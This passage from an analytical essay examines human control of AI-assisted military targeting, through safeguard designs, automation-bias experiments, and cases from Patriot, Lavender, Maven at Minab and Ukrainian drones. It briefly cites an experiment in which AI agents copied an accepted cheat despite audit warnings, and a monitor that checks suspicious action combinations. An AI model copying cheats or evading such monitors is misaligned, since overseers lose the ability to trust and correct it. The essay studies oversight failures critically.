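The last layer can enforce only what it can measure. It can check position and time but not whether wounded soldiers are present. The commander could ban attacks along the whole east road during the evacuation, which would save the unmarked truck without anyone having to recognise it. The ban would also let ammunition through, and it would not protect the convoy on another road.

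#### Independent information for the reviewer

The officer can recover what the recognition model discarded only from a second source, which must be unlikely to make the same error. Another company's program analysing the same photograph could easily repeat the error, but a scout at the loading point could report the stretchers.

This remedy takes time and people, so an army can't provide it for every nomination. It could reserve the remedy for cases where the proxy is known to be weak, such as trucks heading away from the front. Consistency tests could help find others. Gorbett and colleagues have a model label both a claim and its opposite as true or false. If it labels both true, it has made an error. But the test misses errors that are consistent, as when a truck is carrying wounded and the model labels "this truck carries no wounded" true and the opposite false.

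#### A record of where each claim came from

A provenance record lists the sensor, software version, threshold and edits behind each statement on the officer's screen. It could show that two apparently separate reports of a military truck came from one photograph, that the summary had left out the words "probably returning with casualties", or that the detector had scored a mark at 0.58.

The record can protect people only if somebody reads it in time, and an officer with dozens of nominations won't open every file. Software could flag a few kinds of change, such as a deleted exception or a score just below the threshold. After a strike, the full record would help investigators trace the loss to particular people's choices. It would still omit anything that no layer captured, such as stretchers that only a scout had seen.

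#### A default to abort

A weapon that strikes unless it receives an order to stop may kill people because a message was lost. If the weapon instead needs fresh confirmation before striking, a lost message means the strike doesn't happen. When the chain loses 14 of every 100 messages, the first design carries out 14 of every 100 strikes that someone tried to stop, and the second blocks 14 of every 100 strikes that someone tried to confirm.

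This protects against silence but not against false information. An officer whose screen shows only "military truck" may well confirm the attack on the wounded. A check just before the action is more useful if it looks for known dangers. Zhang and colleagues built software that intervened when a suspicious combination of updates became active. It cut the rate of combined failures to at most 1.27 per cent while checking only 20 to 34 per cent of actions. A weapon could similarly be built to require a closer check whenever a supply truck is driving away from the front. This method works only if someone has already recognised that the combination matters.

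Stopping safely is also harder for a munition than for most machines. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act, under which human overseers must be able to bring a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, but engineers could usefully ask what a safe state would be for a munition. A car can stop at the roadside, but a munition in the air has limited fuel and has to come down somewhere, so its planners need to choose an empty place beforehand. An enemy could also prevent every attack by jamming the confirmations. That may be tolerable in a search for trucks, but a ship's gun that held fire whenever its link failed would leave the crew defenceless.

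#### Damage reports to someone who can halt operations

A report after a strike can't help the people already hit, but it can prevent the next mistake. Suppose ten vehicles carrying wounded cross the search area each day and the weapons hit 14 per cent of them. If the army takes 30 days to discover the fault, the weapons will have hit about 42 vehicles. If it discovers the fault within a day, they will have hit one or two.

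The reports must include information from outside the targeting chain, because the drone that photographs the wreck may send its images to the same recognition model that misidentified the truck. Medics, aid workers and hospitals may know who was inside. Some reports will be mistaken, and an enemy may invent others to stop the attacks, so someone has to check them quickly.

The reports should go to an officer with the power to suspend a profile everywhere while engineers investigate. The crew that launched the weapon can stop its own attacks, but other units may be using the same profile and software. A warning in a shared database may not be enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so most agents still copied it. Targeting software is a different case, but withdrawing the faulty profile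 until someone has corrected it is safer than relying on a warning.

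## Whether people correct the machine: experiments

Most safeguards in a targeting chain still depend on an officer who refuses when the machine is wrong. Automation bias leads people to accept bad proposals. People can also refuse good ones because of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's advice. Researchers have run experiments on both tendencies, mostly with students, online volunteers and cadets. Interpreting the results requires a way to measure what a reviewer adds.

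### Why an approval rate proves nothing

In a hypothetical example, software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and three officers each review the list.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals refused | Right proposals refused | Approval rate | Approved targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% | 90% |
| Officer who spots every error | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 100% |
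| Officer who refuses one in ten without looking | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Officer who doubts only good proposals | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 90% | 89% |

All three officers approve 90 per cent of proposals, but only one of them improves the list. The officer who refuses proposals without looking at them leaves the list as accurate as the software made it and rejects nine good targets. An approval rate of 100 per cent doesn't prove negligence either, because the software may have made no mistakes that day.

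To tell these officers apart, testers have to know the right answers. They can plant errors, for example by mixing in old footage of a truck that they know was carrying wounded soldiers. They then count how many planted errors the officer catches and how many correct proposals the officer wrongly refuses. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that the officer refuses, and *f* the share of right proposals that the officer refuses. After the review, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

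e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

This is lower than *e* only if *c* is greater than *f*. An officer who refuses good and bad proposals at the same rate adds no judgement, however often they refuse.

A reviewer who improves the list may still block too many right strikes. If the officer catches half of the 10 wrong proposals and refuses a tenth of the 90 right ones, the share of wrong targets falls from 10 to about 6 per cent. The review has prevented five wrong strikes and blocked nine right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed target. Most people would accept that result in a search near a town, but perhaps not when defending a ship under missile attack.

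Testers also need to know how well the officer performs without the software. Otherwise they may credit the officer with improving on the software and fail to notice that the software has made the officer perform worse.

### From paper missiles to a random robot

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, they would have to choose which missile to send, possibly from a strike of 128. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether a computer's suggestions would help. They gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training, then had them work from printed sketches of a display. One version showed only data about the missiles, while the other also highlighted suggested solutions.

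Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation didn't necessarily improve performance and could lead to automation bias, and the design automated the choice of missile as little as possible. Noel Sharkey later used research on a Tomahawk interface to argue against having humans approve targets selected by a machine. But these students were choosing a missile, not deciding whether an attack was justified.

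*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that decision with a simulated drone mission, run with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

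Although the robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online when it disagreed. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

People almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed, so one can estimate how the person and robot did together over all the trials:

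| Experiment | Person alone | Robot alone | Person after hearing the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 72% | 50% | about 63% |
| Online | 65% | 50% | about 53% |

In both experiments, people and the robot together did better than the robot alone, though only slightly online. But at least online, the robot's advice worsened people's answers more than their judgement improved the robot's. An army that compared the pair only with the robot would report a success in both experiments.

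The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They couldn't look at the marked images again, received no feedback on their accuracy, and had been told that the robot could process images. Those who changed their minds had also been less sure to begin with. The experiments therefore show how people treat advice they can't check, and an officer whose screen shows only a label is often in that position.

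Making the robot less human hardly helped. People reversed 65.1 per cent of the identifications disputed by a version that gave its verdicts in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for the humanoid version. More reassuringly, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task in which people could check some of the advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to say whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change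 their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time in response to an AI's advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But these rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on the machine rather than error.

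In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. It counts errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are out of all these rounds, including the ones in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the chance of following it, as estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

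This is encouraging evidence about future officers, and it is better than the Tomahawk test because it compares military and civilian participants directly. But it doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice while the civilians scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI had become more familiar. The model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but participants were not randomly assigned to military training.

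Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because they count people as following the AI only if they changed their answer to match it. Since only about half the advice was right, the 45 per cent must include many rounds in which people were right from the start and had nothing to change. A better count of wrongful refusals would include only rounds in which the person's first answer was wrong and the machine's was right.

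The experiment also bears on Schwarz's worry that people come to treat a machine as the expert. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. The adviser's record mattered more. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still going on.

Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a description that was unrelated to accuracy. Trusting a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is honest, but if a supplier exaggerates the testing, this trust could lead trained officers to accept more bad advice.

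### Advice on moral questions

Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile has a correct answer, but there may be no agreed answer to how many soldiers a commander should risk to save civilians. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied how advice affects such decisions. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

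After the cadets had chosen, the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer.

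Few cadets said they were simply following the adviser. Many of those who changed their minds gave the adviser's argument about the number of deaths as their own reason. An officer's written justification is therefore weak evidence that the officer reached the decision independently.

By the end, 19 cadets gave civilians more protection than they had at first, and only one gave less. Tossell and colleagues can't say how much of the change came from the advice, because they had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice. All the cadets also heard the two recommendations in the same order, and some may have welcomed the second because it matched what they already believed.

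Van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, looked at how people and software might divide moral decisions between them. Seven Dutch healthcare professionals decided which patients in a simulated pandemic should get intensive care, a bed on a ward or no hospital care. They tried three arrangements:

- The software advised and the person made every decision.
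- The software passed on morally difficult cases, such as two patients who needed the last bed, and handled the rest.
- The software decided everything, using a model of the person's values, while the person watched.

The model of values was crude. It started from the severity of a patient's symptoms, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each of the person's stated preferences about age, profession, gender and family. Combined, these adjustments could keep a severely ill patient out of intensive care.

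Three of the seven preferred to receive advice and make every decision themselves, and two wanted to combine that with the arrangement in which software handed them the difficult cases. When the advice matched their own opinion, they took it as confirmation, although the software had only reproduced the most common choices of ten people with no medical expertise. The confidence of Holbrook's participants similarly rose by about 16 points out of 100 when the random robot agreed with them.

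The triage study relied on interviews with seven people, so it shows which arrangements they found acceptable, not which led to better decisions. The second arrangement has an additional problem for weapons, because software can refer a difficult case only if it detects the difficulty. A program that labels every truck "military truck" won't refer a truck carrying wounded soldiers.

### What helps a reviewer

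More time probably helps people correct the machine. In the 2026 study *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists using AI showed automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases, and time pressure appeared to worsen the effects of that bias. But AI assistance also seemed to reduce the harm that time pressure did to their overall performance. A hurried officer might likewise do better with software on average but make worse mistakes when the software is wrong. The aircraft experiment provides weaker evidence. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could both allow less time and make the aircraft harder to see, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

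*Independent information* gives the reviewer a reason to disagree. Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, and they seldom adopted a wrong answer. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on and usually deferred to the machine. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the guide caused the difference, but the result fits the mathematics of a layered chain, in which a reviewer can recover lost facts only from a source outside the layers that lost them.

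The case for training depends on the cadets' results, with the reservations already given. The earlier survey also suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire if it makes officers feel competent without teaching them how the software fails. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from the Georgetown research centre CSET, uses accidents involving cars, airliners and air defences to argue that training must be combined with better design and procedures. In the aviation cases, the report found that interfaces contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

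Reliable software can make reviewers less alert. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. If an army improves its targeting software, its officers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Planting errors regularly might keep officers attentive as well as measure their performance, though these experiments didn't test that.

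Another proposal is that people *form a judgement before seeing the machine's advice*. Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice arrives, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures to encourage analytical thinking reduced overtrust. But participants in their own experiment had already answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right.

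The drone and aircraft experiments didn't compare people who answered first with people who saw the advice first, so they can't show whether answering first reduces errors. Answering first is still useful for measurement, because if the officer records "not sure, possibly an ambulance" before the software displays "military truck", investigators can see how the software changed the officer's judgment.

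*Explanations* are a less dependable remedy. Van der Waa and colleagues told their participants how confident the software was, which features influenced its choice, and why it had preferred one option to another. They warned that people under time pressure may ignore explanations, and cited research showing that listing the features can mislead people and create false trust. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, favours designs that make people check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

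An explanation also can't replace new evidence. An officer can know why the software classified a vehicle as a "military truck" without knowing who is under the canvas.

### Testing the officer inside the chain

Applying these error rates directly to a targeting headquarters would be a mistake. No lives were at stake in the experiments, and the West Point cadets took part for bonus marks worth 0.1 per cent of their course total. In the drone and aircraft tasks, each person received one simple verdict per image. An officer may instead see a ranked list, a map and a fluent summary by a language model, all based on the same faulty report. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, who may behave differently from cadets.

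An army could get more relevant figures by planting errors in its own chain during exercises. Testers could change a label but leave the original image available. They could also delete "probably returning with casualties" from a summary and give only some officers the full report. If officers with the report catch the error and the others don't, the remedy is to give all officers the report.

The exercise should include busy periods, since an officer who catches errors in ten quiet cases may miss them in the fiftieth case of a night shift. It should also include enough planted errors to give a useful estimate of how often officers miss them. An officer who catches all of 10 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Catching all of 100 would lower that limit to about 3 per cent, provided the planted errors are independent and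 resemble those the software really makes.

Planting errors during real operations would show more realistically how officers behave, but an officer might approve a false target. The army would need a block that stops every planted proposal before it reaches a weapon, whatever the officer decides.

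## What deployed weapons and targeting systems show

Evidence from war bears more directly on human control than experiments do, since nobody dies in an experiment if a volunteer trusts bad advice. Armies keep most of that evidence secret, but enough is public to compare four cases: the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Israel's targeting software in Gaza, the American Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran, and Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots.

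The same five questions apply to each system: who set the criteria for a target, how long a person had to decide, what that person knew independently of the machine, whether anyone could stop the strike, and what records let others reconstruct it. Some of the answers come from official inquiries, and others rest only on unnamed sources or inference.

### Patriot missiles and two friendly aircraft

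A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software sorts objects in the sky into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery fires either on a crew member's command or automatically, depending on the mode.

On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. In findings published the following year, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The classification criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on the aircraft, the board thought. The battery crew had about a minute to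 decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms, and the equipment that would have shown them the wider airspace was still on its way from the United States. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado shootdown, crews kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person acted. Then a false track appeared that looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer told the crew to ready the launchers, meaning only to prepare for a decision. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers removed the last human step, and the system fired immediately.

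In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that the battery operated largely automatically, and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also noted that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, while the enemy had fired only a handful of ballistic missiles at them. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

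The Tornado case gives some support to both main views of control. The criteria were wrong before the crew started work, which suggests that control should be assessed across the whole chain. But with a working link to other radars, the crew might still have recognised the aircraft, so the last judgement seems to matter too. The records are unusually good, partly because Britain lost airmen and held its own inquiry, so the public has findings from a government other than the one whose forces fired.

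Bode and Watts's survey of air defences discusses these shootdowns alongside those of three airliners: an Iranian airliner that the American cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. Crews fired in all three cases, so the cases are evidence about people who relied on what a machine displayed or who lacked a fuller picture, not about machines that fired alone.

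### Lavender in Gaza

Almost everything the public knows about Lavender comes from unnamed sources. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described three programs. Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack. "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home.

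According to these officers, the army chose the examples of known militants from which Lavender learned, and commanders then decided how high a score put someone on the list. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people. After a sample check early in the war found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, the army allowed officers to act on its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

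That check could catch only one kind of mistake, the software marking a woman, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. It would miss a policeman or aid worker who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone, and the officers said such mistakes occurred. The review therefore gave almost no protection to wrongly marked men.

At a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 37,000 people could contain about 3,700 wrong names. The figures don't show that the army wrongly targeted that many people, because the list grew and shrank with the threshold, the sample may not have represented all of it, and the army didn't attack everyone on it.

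An officer could in principle refuse any strike. But the officers told Abraham that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant in the first weeks, and that hours might pass between the alert and the bomb. Some strikes killed a family after the target had left. The officers also said the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets. If that is right, nobody could have measured the real error rate for those strikes.

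The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must independently check whether each target is lawful. The two accounts are partly compatible, since software that combines intelligence about people could be called a database even if it also ranks them. They conflict over whether analysts did the independent checks. The Brennan Center cites media investigations which found that the army failed to sufficiently corroborate targets recommended by AI. These findings support the officers' account, but they also come from journalists. The army has not released its logs, which would show how long each file stayed open and what the analyst looked at.

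### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is a targeting platform that the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software to recognise objects in images. Airwars recounts that in February 2024 a Central Command official said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. This was the first time the US military had publicly linked the software to particular strikes.

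Two years later Maven did much more. The claim that it helped hit 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, comes from a Washington Post report. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carries its opening. According to the extract in OODA Loop, the description of Maven's role came from three people familiar with the system. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that Palantir's software recommends weapons, taking stockpiles into account, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

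Part of this no longer depends on anonymous sources. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior American officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Central Command's own count of strikes had passed 13,000 targets by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

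It is less clear how much Claude, Anthropic's AI model, contributed. Claude is one component of Maven, but some summaries credit it with the whole result. Yu, for example, reports that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets. Defense One (2026) cautions against calling the system "Claude-based" because the chatbot is part of a larger platform. Maven also includes image recognition, databases and maps, and the language model may only have summarised or searched their output.

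Whether Maven makes strikes more accurate is an open question. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early uses of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against the claim that better software has already made war safer for civilians. It doesn't show that the software caused the rise, since commanders may have changed their targets or their rules at the same time.

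### One target every 86 seconds

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average gap of 86 seconds between strikes. People sometimes mistake this for the time someone spent on each target.

The time available to review each target depends on how many teams work at once. One team working alone would have 86 seconds per target, while 100 teams, each reviewing one target at a time, would have about 2.4 hours. Staff can also do much of the work before the war. Twenty teams working eight hours a day for the previous 30 days would have 4,800 hours for 1,000 targets, or nearly five hours per target. These figures are invented, but they show that the same rate of strikes is compatible with careful review or with almost none.

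Other unknowns could mean that targets received less scrutiny than the average time suggests. If staff had to examine 3,000 suggestions to approve 1,000, they had a third as much time for each one. Planners may also have divided their time unevenly, spending days on an underground command post and minutes on a building at the edge of a naval base.

Lavender's 20 seconds is a different kind of figure because an officer reported it as the time he actually took. The nearest equivalent for Iran comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is the time taken to compile a list, and it doesn't show how long anyone then looked at each target on it.

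### The school at Minab

On the same first day, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, most of them children, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead. The first missile hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had gone after the first.

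Two days later, delegates met in Geneva for a week of talks on autonomous weapons. Varella (2026), a disarmament campaigner, says in an account of the session (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*) that innocent people were already suffering from "AI-enabled digital dehumanisation in Iran and Gaza". At that point, nobody had established how the Americans had chosen the school or whether software was involved.

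Official findings since then are limited. The UN mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the damage was not collateral to an attack on the naval base next door, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the Americans had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission also cited civil society organisations that thought the most likely explanation was outdated intelligence and poor verification. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

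The mission worked from satellite images, videos, remains of munitions, interviews and Iranian statements. Such evidence can show which missile hit which floor, but not what an American officer saw on a screen. AP and Anzalone report findings about verification, not AI.

Investigators in the Pentagon's own inquiry have interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to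 withhold them until after the midterm elections. EconoTimes attributes the report of that plan to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published the inquiry nor set a date for doing so. No published official investigation has therefore established whether AI played a part in the strike.

Reports based on unnamed sources fill part of the gap, but their account has changed over time. In March, the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that outdated targeting data was to blame, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the early speculation about AI was wrong. People involved in the internal review later told Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes' summary, that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary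 Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

The reports are easier to reconcile than their headlines. People failed to update a record, the software carried the old label forward, and other people accepted the result. Each layer may have worked as designed. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it is little evidence of control, because an officer who saw only the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" had no more reason to refuse than the officer who sees only "military truck".

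Someone who compared the military's record with public sources could have found the mistake in minutes. The school had once stood inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven, because staff working by hand from the same database might have nominated the same building. Maven contributed to the deaths if it recommended so many sites so quickly that staff skipped a check they would otherwise have made, or if its recommendation led them to trust an old record more than they should have. Bloomberg's sources suggest that both happened, but confirming this would require Maven's logs and the staff's testimony. Lawfare argues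 that the fault lies with Pentagon practice rather than with the use of AI. That could be right about responsibility even if the software made the bad practice more dangerous.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, so that Maven can flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. The military also draws on more public information. Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the official intelligence databases. Officials stress that it doesn't select targets by itself.

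### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

In Ukraine, software guides some drones in the final stage of an attack, after a pilot has chosen the target. The pilot flies a small explosive drone by watching its video feed, but Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. Ukrainian companies have therefore added a small computer that recognises patterns in the camera image. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails, so the attack can continue.

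The pilot chooses one specific object as the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The pilot can take as long to decide as the drone can stay in the air with a working link, and can see the target on live video, sometimes with a second drone providing a view from above. In these respects, pilots have more control than Patriot crews or the officers who approved Lavender's names, even though the drone flies the last stretch on its own.

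Operators can no longer stop the drone once its link fails. If that happens 500 metres from the target and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second, nobody can call it off for the last 18 seconds. That is short compared with the hours a loitering munition may spend searching, but it is long enough for a soldier to surrender or for the software to switch its target from a tank to an ambulance passing behind it.

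Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. That explains why Ukraine wants the technology. But the estimate covers only hits on the chosen target, not how often the drones hit something else.

A small change in software could turn these drones into autonomous weapons. If a drone that lost its target could look for another vehicle of the same type, the pilot would have approved only a type of target. Some drones may already find and attack targets without an operator. In October 2023, New Scientist reported a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that its Saker Scout drone had done this to Russian targets on a small scale. The evidence was the company's own statement, and companies have reasons to exaggerate.

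Records are weakest for the part of an attack where they matter most, after the drone loses its link to the pilot. The pilot's video stops when the link is lost, and the explosion usually destroys any data stored on the drone. Unless another drone is filming, nobody can tell afterwards whether the software stayed on its target. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

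The answers to the five questions line up as follows:

| | Patriot, 2003 | Lavender, Gaza | Maven at Minab | Ukrainian drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | Those who wrote the software's classification rules | The army, through training examples and a threshold | Staff, using old records and software recommendations | The pilot, by marking one object |
| Time to decide | About a minute for the Tornado | About 20 seconds | Unknown | As long as the link and battery last |
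| Independent knowledge | Very little | Very little | Available to the public, apparently not used | Live video, sometimes a second drone |
| Chance to stop it | Until launch, if the crew knew the mode | Until the bomb fell | At least until launch | None after the link fails |
| Records | Inquiries, with published findings | Internal, with outside testimony | An unpublished inquiry and a UN report | Video until the link fails |
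| Main evidence | Official | Unnamed sources | Official on the strike, unnamed sources on Maven | Makers, analysts and inference |

People took part in all four cases, so the presence of a human does not distinguish the better cases from the worse ones. The information that person could get from sources other than the machine is a more reliable way to distinguish them. The comparison is rough, because investigators chose three of the cases after something had gone wrong, and nobody has published a matching sample of proposed strikes that an officer refused after checking a second source.

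### A supplier that tried to set limits

In the same weeks, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which made one of Maven's components. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

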